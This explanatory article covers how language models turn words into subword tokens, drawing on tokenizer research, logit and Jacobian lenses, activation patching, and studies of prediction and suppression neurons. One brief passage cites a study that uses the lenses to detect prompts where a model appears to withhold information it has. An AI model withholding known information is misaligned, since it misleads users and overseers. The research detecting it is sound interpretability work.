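# How language models turn an intended word into its subword tokens

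## Why a model must break words into pieces to write them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. Each token comes from a fixed vocabulary that includes whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and single bytes. Every entry in the vocabulary is a subword token, or piece for short. Most common English words have their own entry, but rarer words and many names do not. The model has to write these in several steps, with a first piece that starts the word and continuation pieces that complete it.

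Since 2022, researchers have found patterns of activity inside the network that stand for a whole word or concept, regardless of how many pieces the word is split into when written. Somewhere between such a pattern and the output, the network has to convert the word into pieces, and each run of the network produces only one piece. This conversion is called retokenization.

### Subword vocabularies

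Developers build the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces, before they train the model. Most use byte-pair encoding, which *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) calls the dominant subword method in modern language models. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it from data compression to translation. Translation systems then had vocabularies of some 30,000 to 50,000 words and looked up other words in a back-up dictionary, which worked poorly for names and long German compounds.

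The algorithm starts with every word as a string of characters plus an end-of-word mark. It counts pairs of adjacent symbols, joins the most frequent pair into one symbol, and repeats this for a set number of merges. Sennrich and colleagues give a toy example with a four-word dictionary: *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*. The first merge joins *r* to the end mark, because *newer* and *wider* both end that way. The next merges build *lo* from *l* and *o*, then *low* from *lo* and *w*, and then a word-final *er*. To split a new word, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the learned merges. *Lower*, which is not in the dictionary, becomes *low* and *er*.

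These merges are based on frequency, not grammar. A standard example is *stragglers*, from Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The tokenizer in that study splits the word into *st*, *rag* and *glers*, whereas a linguist would split it into *straggle*, *-er* and *-s*. The letters *s* and *t* are adjacent in many English words, so they are merged early. *Stragglers* is rare enough that the vocabulary fills up before any merge produces the whole word. A tokenizer trained on different text or with a larger vocabulary may split the word elsewhere or keep it whole.

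*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) reports that vocabularies have grown from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to 128,000 in Llama 3 and 262,000 in Gemma 3. Some recent tokenizers even merge across spaces, so that one token covers several words. Larger vocabularies make split words rarer but don't eliminate them. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, still needs four tokens for *Colosseum* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Adding rare words to the vocabulary is of limited use, because a token that hardly ever occurs in the training text stays under-trained. Splitting is a bigger problem outside English, since the same content can take up to fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. Models that read and write raw bytes avoid a fixed vocabulary of word pieces, but most current open models use byte-level byte-pair encoding or a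 close relative, which falls back on single bytes for any string that has no larger piece.

A string can usually be split into tokens in more than one way. For example, *table* may be written as a single token or as *ta* plus *ble*. The tokenizer returns only one of these splits, called the canonical segmentation, but the output step doesn't prevent a model from writing another.

### One generation step

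Suppose a model has the text "The shepherd went back for the" and will write *stragglers* next. The tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and an embedding matrix maps each token to a vector, which is a list of numbers. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each vector has 1,600 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 2,560 in Gemma-3-4B.

This vector is the start of the residual stream at its position. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it, so the final vector is the sum of the embedding and every layer's output. A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. It can read only the current position and earlier ones, and it assigns each a weight and adds a weighted mix of what it reads to the stream. The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons.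 Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. It then adds its own fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by its activation.

Much of the evidence on retokenization concerns single neurons, which may not be a sensible unit to study because many respond to several unrelated things. When Elhage and colleagues gave evaluators a minute or two per neuron, the evaluators found one plausible theme for only about 35% of the neurons in ordinary models. More recent evidence is more favorable to studying neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, which are separate networks trained to break activity into simpler features.

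After the last layer, a normalization step rescales the final vector h, and the unembedding matrix W turns the result into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

logits = Norm(h) · W

p(t) = exp(logit of t) / sum over all tokens v of exp(logit of v)

The matrix W has one column per token. A token's logit is the dot product of its column with the normalized vector, so it is high when the two point the same way. The program that runs the model takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. The network computes a prediction at every position of the input, but the program uses only the last one to extend the text.

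### What the output step leaves out

W has a column for *st* but none for *stragglers*, so the whole word has no logit, however clearly the final vector encodes it. At the position of *the*, the model can therefore output only its first piece, *st*, which also begins many other words.

At the next position the input is *st*. Its embedding is the same in every text, so it contains no information about the shepherd. Whatever narrows *st* down to *stragglers* has to come through attention to earlier positions. Attention in a given layer reads the vectors that enter that layer. If a representation of *stragglers* first formed at *the* in layer 25, the computation at *st* could use it only from layer 26 onwards. Later positions can't read the last layer's output at all and receive only the token it produced.

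That token may not be the one the network scored highest. If *lambs* scored highest but the random draw picked *st*, the next run has to continue a word that begins with *st*. So the network cannot rely only on a stored representation of the intended word. It must also be able to work out a plausible word from the pieces already written, and Elhage and colleagues found late-layer neurons that fire on a piece like *st* and raise the score of *rag*.

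### How models read split words

The reverse process, detokenization, is better understood. In their early layers, models assemble the pieces of an input word into a word-level representation, usually at the word's last piece. Elhage and colleagues gave the first account of this, with examples such as an early neuron that fires on the *ing* of *Trend|ing*, and called their picture of the layers very preliminary. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested it on real multi-token words in Llama2-7B. They inserted the vector from a word's last piece into a new prompt for repeating the word. The model produced the full word in 64% of cases when the vector came from layers 5 to 7, though for 22.6% of words no layer worked. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, showed from GPT-2's weights alone that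 first-layer attention links pieces that belong together, such as *Liber* and *tarian*. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, trace the start of the process in Llama2-7B to the second of its 32 layers (Layer 1, counting from zero). Attention there carries a signal from the earlier piece to the last one, and the MLP combines it with the last piece's own embedding. They found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families, always within roughly the first third of the layers. Their test words all have a single-token form and were split artificially, so the layer-by-layer account may not apply to words like *stragglers*, which have no such form.

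### Reading and changing the residual stream

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020), is the simplest way to follow a prediction through the layers. It applies the model's own output step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the network stopped there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. This works because all layers add to the same stream, which tends to keep intermediate vectors in roughly the same coordinates as the final one. In GPT-2 the early readings are often nonsense or shallow guesses, and they improve with depth. One of nostalgebraist's examples involves a split word. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first gives *oreceptor* as the continuation and only in later layers the correct *oregressive*. This is only one example, but it fits the idea that a model works out the rest of a word afresh after each piece.

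The lens cannot identify a multi-token word because it outputs only vocabulary tokens, and as Kaplan and colleagues point out, a multi-token word has no vector of its own to compare with. A reading of *st* looks the same whether the stream holds *stragglers* or another word that begins with that token.

The lens also shows only what a vector resembles, and the network may not use that resemblance. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) gives examples from Gemma-3-4B in which a lens shows a word the model doesn't use or misses one it does. In prompts asking for the capital of the state or country that contains a given city, the name of that state or country was readable both at the city's token and at the answer position. Swapping the name for another at the city's token could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time, but the model did not use the name at the answer position. The missed words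 came from prompts asking for a given word's opposite, tested with the Jacobian lens, a variant that first maps an intermediate vector to the final layer by its average linear effect there. At layer 4, this lens ranked the given word only about 200th at its own token, yet replacing that token's vector with the one for a different word changed the answer to match in 80% of cases.

That replacement is called activation patching, which tests what an activation causes. Lincroft and colleagues explain the method with two prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. The experimenter runs both, copies the activation at one layer and position from the Eiffel run, and runs the Colosseum prompt again with the copy replacing the original activation. If the answer changes from *Rome* to *Paris*, the copied activation was enough to produce *Paris* in that context. In their demonstration,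 the layer-20 vector at *Tower* had this effect, although the logit lens ranked *France* first there and *Paris* third.

Busigin and Pinter used patching to locate detokenization. Llama2-7B forms a good representation of *poor* from the split *po|or*, but a bad one of *error* from *err|or*. They copied the Layer 1 attention output at *or* from the first run into the second, and did the same for 6,409 such pairs. On average, this closed 53% of the gap between the unpatched run and a successful reconstruction of the first word. Under a slightly different measure, the same patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words but 6.2% for ordinary two-word sequences that share their last word, so the effect is largely specific to assembling words.

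Repeating a patch at every layer also shows when information moves between positions. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma a prompt whose answer was *Moscow* and replaced the vector at *Russia* with the one for *Japan*. The patch changed the answer to *Tokyo* at layers up to 21 but had no such effect from layer 22 onward, because the information needed for the answer had already moved to later positions.

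A patch copies the entire vector, including any information from the other prompt besides the word of interest, so a successful patch does not show that the word itself caused the change. The result also applies only to that pair of prompts, so researchers repeat patches over many pairs. If a patch changes nothing, the relevant information may be at another layer or position.

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary by setting its output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and measuring what the model loses. When Busigin and Pinter zeroed the Layer 1 MLP output at the last piece of split words, the similarity between the resulting representation and that of the unsplit word fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Beyond Layer 3, removing any one MLP left the similarity above 0.93. Part of such a loss can come from the disturbance itself, since zero may be a value that later layers never receive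 in normal operation, and the average is a milder substitute.

Small losses are harder to interpret than large ones, because other components can make up for the missing one. Busigin and Pinter saw this in words they had split into five pieces, where the middle pieces pass information to the last. They overwrote the states at the middle positions with states from a failed run, first one at a time and then all together. The joint damage was 1.6 times the sum of the separate damages. Each position had partly compensated for the others, so testing them one at a time understated what the group contributed.

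## At which layers the prediction turns from a word into a token

Elhage and colleagues, who gave the first account of how early layers assemble split words, also proposed that late layers reverse the process. They browsed neurons in models of 16 to 64 layers and saw three rough zones. Early neurons turn tokens into words and phrases, middle neurons respond to more abstract things, such as numbers that count people, and late neurons turn words back into tokens.

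They did not try to be systematic. They hand-picked their examples, used models with an unusual activation function that makes neurons easier to read, and did not report the depth at which one zone ends and the next begins. Finding that depth requires measurements at every layer.

### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) ran separate experiments in which they deleted a single layer, so that the residual stream skipped it, or ran two neighboring layers in reverse order. They did this at every depth in several GPT-2 and Pythia models, using a million tokens from a public training corpus, and compared the output with that of the unmodified model.

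The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy when a middle layer was deleted or swapped with its neighbor. Swapping did less harm than deleting, which suggests that the order of neighboring layers matters little. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the models' predictions and spread their probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, but GPT-2 largely kept its predictions.

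From these results and from logit-lens readings at every layer, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages, starting with detokenization. In the second, "feature engineering", the model builds up information about the text, but the readings hardly move toward the final prediction until about halfway through the network, where "prediction ensembling" begins. Many components then each raise the scores of certain tokens, and their combined effect works like a vote, which would explain why removing one layer does so little harm. In the last few layers, "residual sharpening" removes features that are no longer needed and lowers the scores of tokens that don't fit.

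The evidence for separating the last two stages is mostly a count of neurons. Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens are most common about 85% of the way through the model and become less common after that. In the last few layers, neurons that lower scores outnumber them, and the MLPs make their largest contributions to the residual stream. "Sharpening" doesn't describe every model, because in some Pythia models the prediction becomes less certain in the final layers. These layers may therefore also correct overconfidence.

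This is indirect evidence about retokenization. The averages cover all kinds of tokens, and Lad and colleagues warn that they may hide what happens to any particular kind. The Pythia result shows that the last two layers have to run in the right order, but not that they convert words into tokens.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens's assumption of shared coordinates holds fairly well late in the network but poorly early on. A late jump in its readings could therefore mean that the model has only just formed a prediction, or that an earlier prediction has only just become readable.

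In July 2026 a team at Anthropic replaced the assumption with a measurement. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, of Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses one matrix J_ℓ for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of [ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ]

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) · W )

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual-stream vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h(final, t′) is the vector at the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a square table in which each entry is the rate at which one number in h(final, t′) changes as one number in h(ℓ, t) changes.

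A Jacobian from a single text reflects both the intermediate vector's general effect on what the model is likely to say and how the model uses that vector in that particular text. Averaging over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens is meant to keep only the general effect. Multiplying h_ℓ by the averaged matrix J_ℓ converts it to the coordinates of the final layer. Norm, W and the softmax are the model's own output step. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

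Because of the condition t′ ≥ t, a high-scoring token is one that the vector makes the model more likely to write at some point from here on, not necessarily next. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, Gurnee and colleagues departed from the formula by aiming the lens at the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier. They suspect that the last layer mostly calibrates next-token probabilities.

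Like the logit lens, the J-lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it has none for a word split into several tokens. When the model represents photosynthesis, the lens can show at most the piece *phot*. The same study includes a whole-word variant, the template lens.

### Four measurements on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100, so "layer 38" is 38% of the way through the network, and neighboring samples are about four points apart.

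They took four measurements at each sampled layer:

- Next-token agreement is the share of positions at which the model's own top prediction is among the lens's highest-scoring tokens.
- Excess kurtosis describes the shape of the scores across the vocabulary. It is near zero for a bell curve and high if a few tokens stand far above the rest.
- Persistence is how often the lens's top token stays on top at nearby positions, compared with the same readings in shuffled order.
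- Dimensionality is the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to account for most of the variation among the lens's token directions.

| Measurement | Before about layer 38 | Layers 38 to 92 | After layer 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token agreement | Near zero | Small step up, then a slow rise | Steep jump |
| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence | Near the shuffled level | High | Falls back toward the shuffled level |
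| Dimensionality | Low | High | Rises a little further |

In the early layers, the lens shows almost nothing. In the middle band it clearly shows a few tokens, which tend to stay the same from one position to the next and are mostly not the token the model is about to write. In the last layers the top token is usually the next one, so it changes at every step. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle band the workspace, after a theory of consciousness in neuroscience, and the final layers the "motor" layers, because their contents drive the immediate output. Comparing how the token directions are arranged at each pair of layers gave the same three blocks.

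The method itself causes some of the late change. Near the lens's target layer, little of the network is left for the Jacobian J_ℓ to summarize, so J_ℓ approaches the identity and the readings must converge on the output. High agreement at the very end is therefore expected. It is more informative that agreement stays so low until then, even though the readings are already clear and stable.

One of the study's examples involves a split word. Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. At *ook*, the second-to-last piece of *crookedly*, the readings in the middle of the network included *fruit*, *thinking* and *orange*. They switched to *edly*, the next piece, only in the final layers. When the side task was to work out 3² − 2, *nine* and then *seven* appeared before the same switch. *Understanding AI from the Inside*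 (2026), a survey, calls the late readings uninformative because they collapse toward the output. That criticism is fair if the aim is to find hidden reasoning, but the collapse is what makes these readings interesting for the study of split words.

This example covers only one word, which the model was copying from the prompt, and copying may work differently from composing a word. The lens also has no direction for *crookedly*, so it could not have shown the whole word in the middle layers even if the model represented it there.

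### Doubts about the lens

All four measurements depend on the lens, so the bands could be an artifact of it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and report an experiment that doesn't use the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a blend of two country names' embeddings and varied the proportions. At each layer, they measured where the activation lay on the line between those for the two unblended countries. In the early layers, the activation shifted smoothly with the proportions. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched between them at a threshold.

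This is good evidence that something changes at layer 38. The late boundary matters more for writing words, but the experiment gives no evidence about it, because the flip stays about equally sharp in all later layers. Gurnee and colleagues call their choice of this boundary "somewhat post-hoc" and say they have no principled definition of a motor representation. The best outside support is the neuron count by Lad and colleagues, which also shows a change in the last 10–15% of the network. Wes Gurnee is an author of both studies, but they used different models, and the count doesn't use the J-lens.

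Ostrow (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out that the lens favors directions along which a small change grows from layer to layer, stays roughly constant across positions and has a consistent effect in different texts. This makes the persistence measurement harder to interpret, since the lens may find steady content partly because it favors directions with steady effects across positions. That preference can't be the whole explanation, because persistence is low in the early layers and again in the last layers.

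In an informal test on GPT-2, the J-lens ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Refitting the J-lens on more text didn't help. Next-token agreement is a poor measure of this lens, however, because Gurnee and colleagues built it to find what the model is working with rather than to guess the output early. On Sonnet 4.5, too, it did worst on this measure of the three lenses they compared, which they consider desirable. But the GPT-2 test also scored tokens up to five positions ahead, where a lens that averages over later positions should do well, and the J-lens still did worse than the logit lens. It is therefore not a better predictor in every model. The test didn't address whether GPT-2 has a middle band.

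The J-lens does better than the logit lens at the job it was made for. Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to think of a specific word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found the word more reliably on all six, though only modestly so on two. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the two lenses on a smaller model, Minerva-7B, using prompts where the model appears to withhold information it has. In the middle band, the J-lens detected 25 such prompts, and the logit lens detected 21 of those 25 and no others. In early layers, each lens detected some that the other missed, which looks like noise.

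The choice of lens can also change the layer at which a token seems to appear. Gurnee and colleagues included the tuned lens, an earlier method that trains a separate map at each layer to predict the model's final output. On a prompt whose answer, *red*, depends on first thinking of Mars, the tuned lens gave *red* from layer 38 onward. The J-lens gave *color*, then *Mars*, then *red*. A trained map can learn to predict the result of a computation before the model has finished it, so an early *red* from the tuned lens doesn't mean that the model has already selected the token.

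Anthropic also asked Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, for a public review. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda accepts the central claim that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, which the J-lens can partly read. He is less convinced by the more detailed claims about its structure, including the layer bands, and suspects that some won't hold in other models. He also points out that most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from counting later positions. Versions restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

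Nanda and two colleagues repeated parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They found the same blocks of layers, but less clearly, and the middle band looked like two or three overlapping ones. Their experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks may be due to their own errors or to Qwen being a weaker model. In questions that need an intermediate fact, replacing the answer's direction always worked better than replacing the intermediate's. On Sonnet 4.5, replacing the intermediate had taken effect at earlier layers than replacing the answer, which was a main argument that the two are separate steps. Nanda explains the difference by saying that the questions Qwen could handle were too easy, with pairs like France and Paris that are already close together in the model.

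### Meaning before language

Multilingual models offer another way to study the order in which they determine meaning and tokens, because the same meaning has different tokens in different languages. Lad and colleagues cite earlier work that divides translation inside a model into an input space, a concept space and an output space. On that account, the model determines the meaning before the language in which to express it.

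Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it correctly answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the J-lens showed the Chinese answer, the English tokens *big* and *bigger*, and the word *Chinese*. When they swapped the directions for *big* and *bigger* with those for *long* and *longer*, the model answered 长 ("long"). Editing directions labeled in English changed the meaning of the answer but not its language, so at that point the model could still express the new meaning in Chinese characters.

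Another of their experiments suggests that the word *Chinese* in the readings is not what selects the script, at least for ordinary text. They gave the model a Spanish passage with a question about it and swapped the directions for *Spanish* and *French*. When asked how to say hello in the language of the passage, the model changed its answer from *Hola* to *Bonjour*. When asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The pattern was similar across eight passages. So the model uses the readable label when a task requires naming or reasoning about the language, while something the lens doesn't capture keeps continuous text in the right language.

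Nanda doubts that the prominence of English means the model favors it. The vectors for *big* and 大 are probably similar, and the English one may be longer because English tokens are more common. It would then rank higher among the top tokens even if the model's representation favored neither language. The multilingual results held up on Qwen, where Nanda's team used the Chinese tokens as a comparison. But on ambiguous English sentences, such as a line of poetry with no context, Qwen's readings often contained Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean". The J-lens can show these phrases because each is a single token in Qwen's vocabulary. The language of a middle-layer reading therefore depends partly on the tokenizer, and is weak evidence that a model "thinks" in that language.

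The order holds despite these doubts. In the antonym example, both the logit lens and the J-lens showed *opposite* first, then *big* or *large*, and the Chinese character last.

### How sharp the change is

The switch to motor layers looks abrupt on the published charts for Sonnet 4.5, partly because the charts show only a sample of the layers. The samples are about four points apart, and only two lie beyond layer 92, so a change spread over several real layers would still look like a jump. Gurnee and colleagues say that the sampling exaggerates the sharpness of the blocks.

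Other results from the same study suggest a more gradual change from word to token. Next-token agreement rises slowly through the middle band, and the next token sometimes appears there. When the model had to think of a sport and then name it, *Soccer* was prominent at layer 92, just before the answer. Across fourteen such categories, the lens's ranking of the candidates matched the model's output more closely toward the end of the band.

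The clearest causal evidence comes from 63 sentences that each imply something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre. In this example, the model had to name either the implied country or a different one. Gurnee and colleagues removed the direction for the implied answer (here *France*) at either layers 38–54 or layers 75–92. Removing it at the later layers made the model less likely to write *France* under both instructions. Removing it at the earlier layers hardly affected naming, but the model failed to avoid the word about five times as often. This suggests that by layer 75 the direction makes the model more likely to say the word, well before the lens readings turn into next-token predictions. At the earlier layers it has a different role, which apparently includes keeping the word out of the answer.

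Dividing the network by depth will therefore misclassify some output-related activity. Gurnee and colleagues classified single features, extracted with sparse autoencoders, by function. They counted a feature as motor if the next token in the text was among the feature's ten highest-scoring lens tokens in more than 10% of the places where it was most active. The cutoff is arbitrary, but the criterion doesn't assume that the change happens at one layer.

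Gurnee and colleagues also saw more gradual transitions in some of their models, sometimes with smaller blocks inside the large ones, much as Nanda's team did in Qwen. Lad and colleagues say that the borders between their stages are fuzzy and that a model can be in more than one stage at once. In GPT-2 and most of Microsoft's Phi models, the logit-lens prediction approached the final one steeply and smoothly. In Pythia it did so more slowly, sometimes speeding up in the last tenth of the network.

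Attention normally matters less relative to the MLPs in deeper layers, but in GPT-2 it becomes more important again in the final layer. Lad and colleagues speculate that this is because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them. Its last layers would then have to return to the coordinates of the input tokens, and may need attention for that, as the first layers do.

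## How the final layers score candidate first pieces

Late layers can influence the next token only through the logits. If the model is about to write *stragglers*, the first logit that matters is the one for *st*. That logit is a sum of many contributions, and researchers can calculate how much each attention head and neuron adds. They have used this method to find neurons that raise or lower the logits of particular sets of tokens, and others that make the whole prediction more or less certain.

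### What a logit is made of

The sum that makes up the final vector h can be written out term by term. Its terms are the embedding e, a vector a_k from each attention head k (each layer has several heads, which run in parallel), and each neuron's output vector v_i times its activation n_i. Normalization divides the sum by its standard deviation σ, and w_st is the column of W for *st*:

h = e + Σ a_k + Σ n_i v_i

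logit(st) = w_st · h / σ = [ w_st · e + Σ w_st · a_k + Σ n_i (w_st · v_i) ] / σ

The formula omits constant terms and assumes that the experimenter has already centered the vectors and multiplied the normalization's learned scale into W, as is standard. If a neuron has an activation of 3, w_st · v_i is 0.8 and σ is 4, the neuron adds 0.6 to the logit of *st*. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a component that adds the same amount to every token's logit does not change them.

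*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) gives an example for attention heads, using prompts in which one name occurs twice and the correct answer is another name. The researchers replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time, to find the head whose replacement most weakened the model's preference for the correct name. In a model with 160 million parameters, that head directed an average of 93% of its attention to the second occurrence of the repeated name and directly contributed −6.22 to that name's logit. The corresponding heads in models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters contributed −2.10 and −7.27.

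This breakdown counts only direct contributions, but a neuron in layer 20 may matter mainly because of its effect on layer 25. If the breakdown treats σ as fixed, it also ignores how each component changes the size of every other contribution by changing σ.

### Words that share a first piece

Because *stragglers* has no column in W, a head or neuron that favors the word can only raise *st*, which also helps every other word that begins with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are the three leading candidates after "The shepherd went back for the":

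| Word | Pieces | Probability of the word | Probability of its first piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| *stragglers* | *st*, *rag*, *glers* | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| *stalwarts* | *st*, *al*, *warts* | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| *soldiers* | *soldiers* | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The remaining 0.10 is spread thinly over words with other first pieces. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, writes *st*, because the probabilities of the two words that begin with it add up to 0.55. At the next step, *rag* has a probability of 0.30/0.55, or 0.545, and *al* has 0.455. Greedy decoding therefore writes *rag* and then *glers*, although *soldiers* was the more likely word. If *stragglers* and *stalwarts* each had their own column, greedy decoding would choose *soldiers*.

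Sampling each token according to its probability avoids the problem, because *stragglers* appears 0.55 × 0.545 = 30% of the time, as it should. But many applications sample at a lower temperature, dividing all logits by a number below 1 to favor likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, *stragglers* would appear about 42% of the time and *soldiers* 29%.

A model can arrive at 0.55 just by learning to predict the next token, without needing to add up the probabilities of whole words. If 55% of similar training texts continue with one of the two words, *st* is the correct next token in 55% of them. Pooling is therefore no evidence that the model represents either word as a whole. The example also assumes that the model can write each word in only one way.

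### Neurons that raise or lower sets of tokens

The last term of the formula suggests a way to interpret a neuron from its weights. The dot product of the neuron's output vector with each column of W gives one number per vocabulary token. These numbers show which tokens' scores the neuron raises or lowers when it is active. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) calculated a closely related measure for all neurons in five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training.

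They sorted the neurons by the shape of these numbers. One measure was kurtosis, which is high here if a neuron strongly affects only a few tokens. The other was skewness, the average of ((x − m)/s)³, where x is the effect on one token and m and s are the mean and standard deviation over the vocabulary. It is positive if the extreme effects are mostly increases and negative if they are mostly decreases. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) still uses both measures for this purpose. Three patterns stood out:

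- Prediction neurons have high kurtosis and positive skewness. One raises the integers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years.
- Suppression neurons have high kurtosis and negative skewness. One lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- Partition neurons shift most of the vocabulary, with one group of tokens going up and the other down. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers the others.

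The partition neuron is the example most relevant to split words. In GPT-2's vocabulary, a token that starts a new word usually includes the space before it, so this neuron helps determine whether the model starts a new word or continues the current one, though tokens without a space also include punctuation.

As in the neuron counts by Lad and colleagues, prediction neurons became common in the second half of the network and gave way to suppression neurons at the end. The pattern was nearly identical in all five copies. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found much the same in five Pythia models, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which suggests that the pattern isn't a side effect of GPT-2's shared input and output matrix. But the numbers vary a lot between model families. In the counts by Lad's team, prediction neurons made up nearly 15% of a layer in Microsoft's Phi models and suppression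 neurons 25%, five to eight times their density in GPT-2.

The name "suppression neuron" is a little misleading, because these neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set whose probability they lower. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues think they respond when such a token is plausible but not certain, and keep the model from becoming too confident in it. Many prediction and suppression neurons act on the same set of tokens. If their errors are somewhat independent, together they can give a better estimate than any one of them.

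Lad and colleagues tested this idea with the ending *-ing*. They built a set of examples, each with 24 tokens of context, and *ing* was the next token in half of them. They picked 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons and trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to predict from the neurons' activations whether *ing* came next. Some probes used a single neuron and others used a group, and every group was more accurate than any single neuron. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, with an accuracy close to the model's own. Groups of prediction neurons were more accurate than the model.

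The comparison with the model favors the probes, because they chose between two equally common outcomes, while GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens. The probes also show only that the neurons carry information about the ending, and the model may not use it in the same way. The advantage of groups over single neurons doesn't depend on this comparison, and it supports the idea of a vote. But *ing* is a continuation piece here, so this is evidence about finishing a word and only indirectly about choosing its first piece.

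### Output neurons in newer models

Most of this work used GPT-2 and Pythia, which are old and small by current standards. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) reports prediction and suppression neurons in OLMo-7B, again mostly in the last layers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts these neurons in ordinary models and in looped ones, which run the same block of layers several times before producing a token, and finds a broadly similar pattern over depth. Most looped models have them mainly in their closing layers, which run only once, but Ouro also has some in the repeated block. Its internal state therefore moves toward output tokens at the end of each pass, and the first layers of the next pass have to convert it back.

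OLMo-7B and the Llama models have gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two signals and can be strongly negative. A negative activation reverses the neuron's effect, so a neuron whose weights suggest that it suppresses certain tokens may raise their scores in some texts. In these models, the weights are a better guide to which tokens a neuron affects than to whether it raises or lowers their scores.

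*Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B*, a 2025 forum post, lists the tokens that best match each of 20 neurons at layer 13 of 16. For one neuron these are *St*, *st* and *-st*, with and without a space in front, and for another they are variants of *det*. Most of the others weakly match a few unrelated fragments. Strong matches are more common in later layers, and the post raises the possibility that such neurons translate concepts back into tokens.

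To begin *stragglers*, the model would need a neuron that raises the score of *st*. But the post ranks tokens by the absolute size of the match, so this neuron might lower their scores instead. *St* is also an abbreviation for *Saint* and *Street*, and the post doesn't test when the neuron is active or what happens without it.

Researchers have counted output neurons more often than they have tested their causal effect as a group. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues also compared activations over 100 million tokens and found that 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one of five copies of GPT-2 medium had close counterparts in the other four. Almost all of these "universal" neurons in the later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up with five GPT-2 models trained from scratch, found that removing universal neurons clearly worsened predictions.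 Those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect, so the result is weak evidence about the late ones.

### Neurons that adjust confidence

Training penalizes large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues examined the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 medium and found one in the last layer that had almost no direct effect on which tokens scored higher than others. A last-layer neuron has no later layers to influence, so σ is the main way it can affect the model's predictions.

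If a neuron adds a large vector that hardly changes any dot product with the columns of W, σ rises and all the other contributions shrink, which has the same effect as raising the temperature. In the invented example, *st* leads *soldiers* by ln(0.55/0.35), or about 0.45 in logits. Doubling σ would cut the lead to 0.23. Greedy decoding would still choose *st*, but *st* would be only 1.25 times as likely as *soldiers* instead of 1.57 times.

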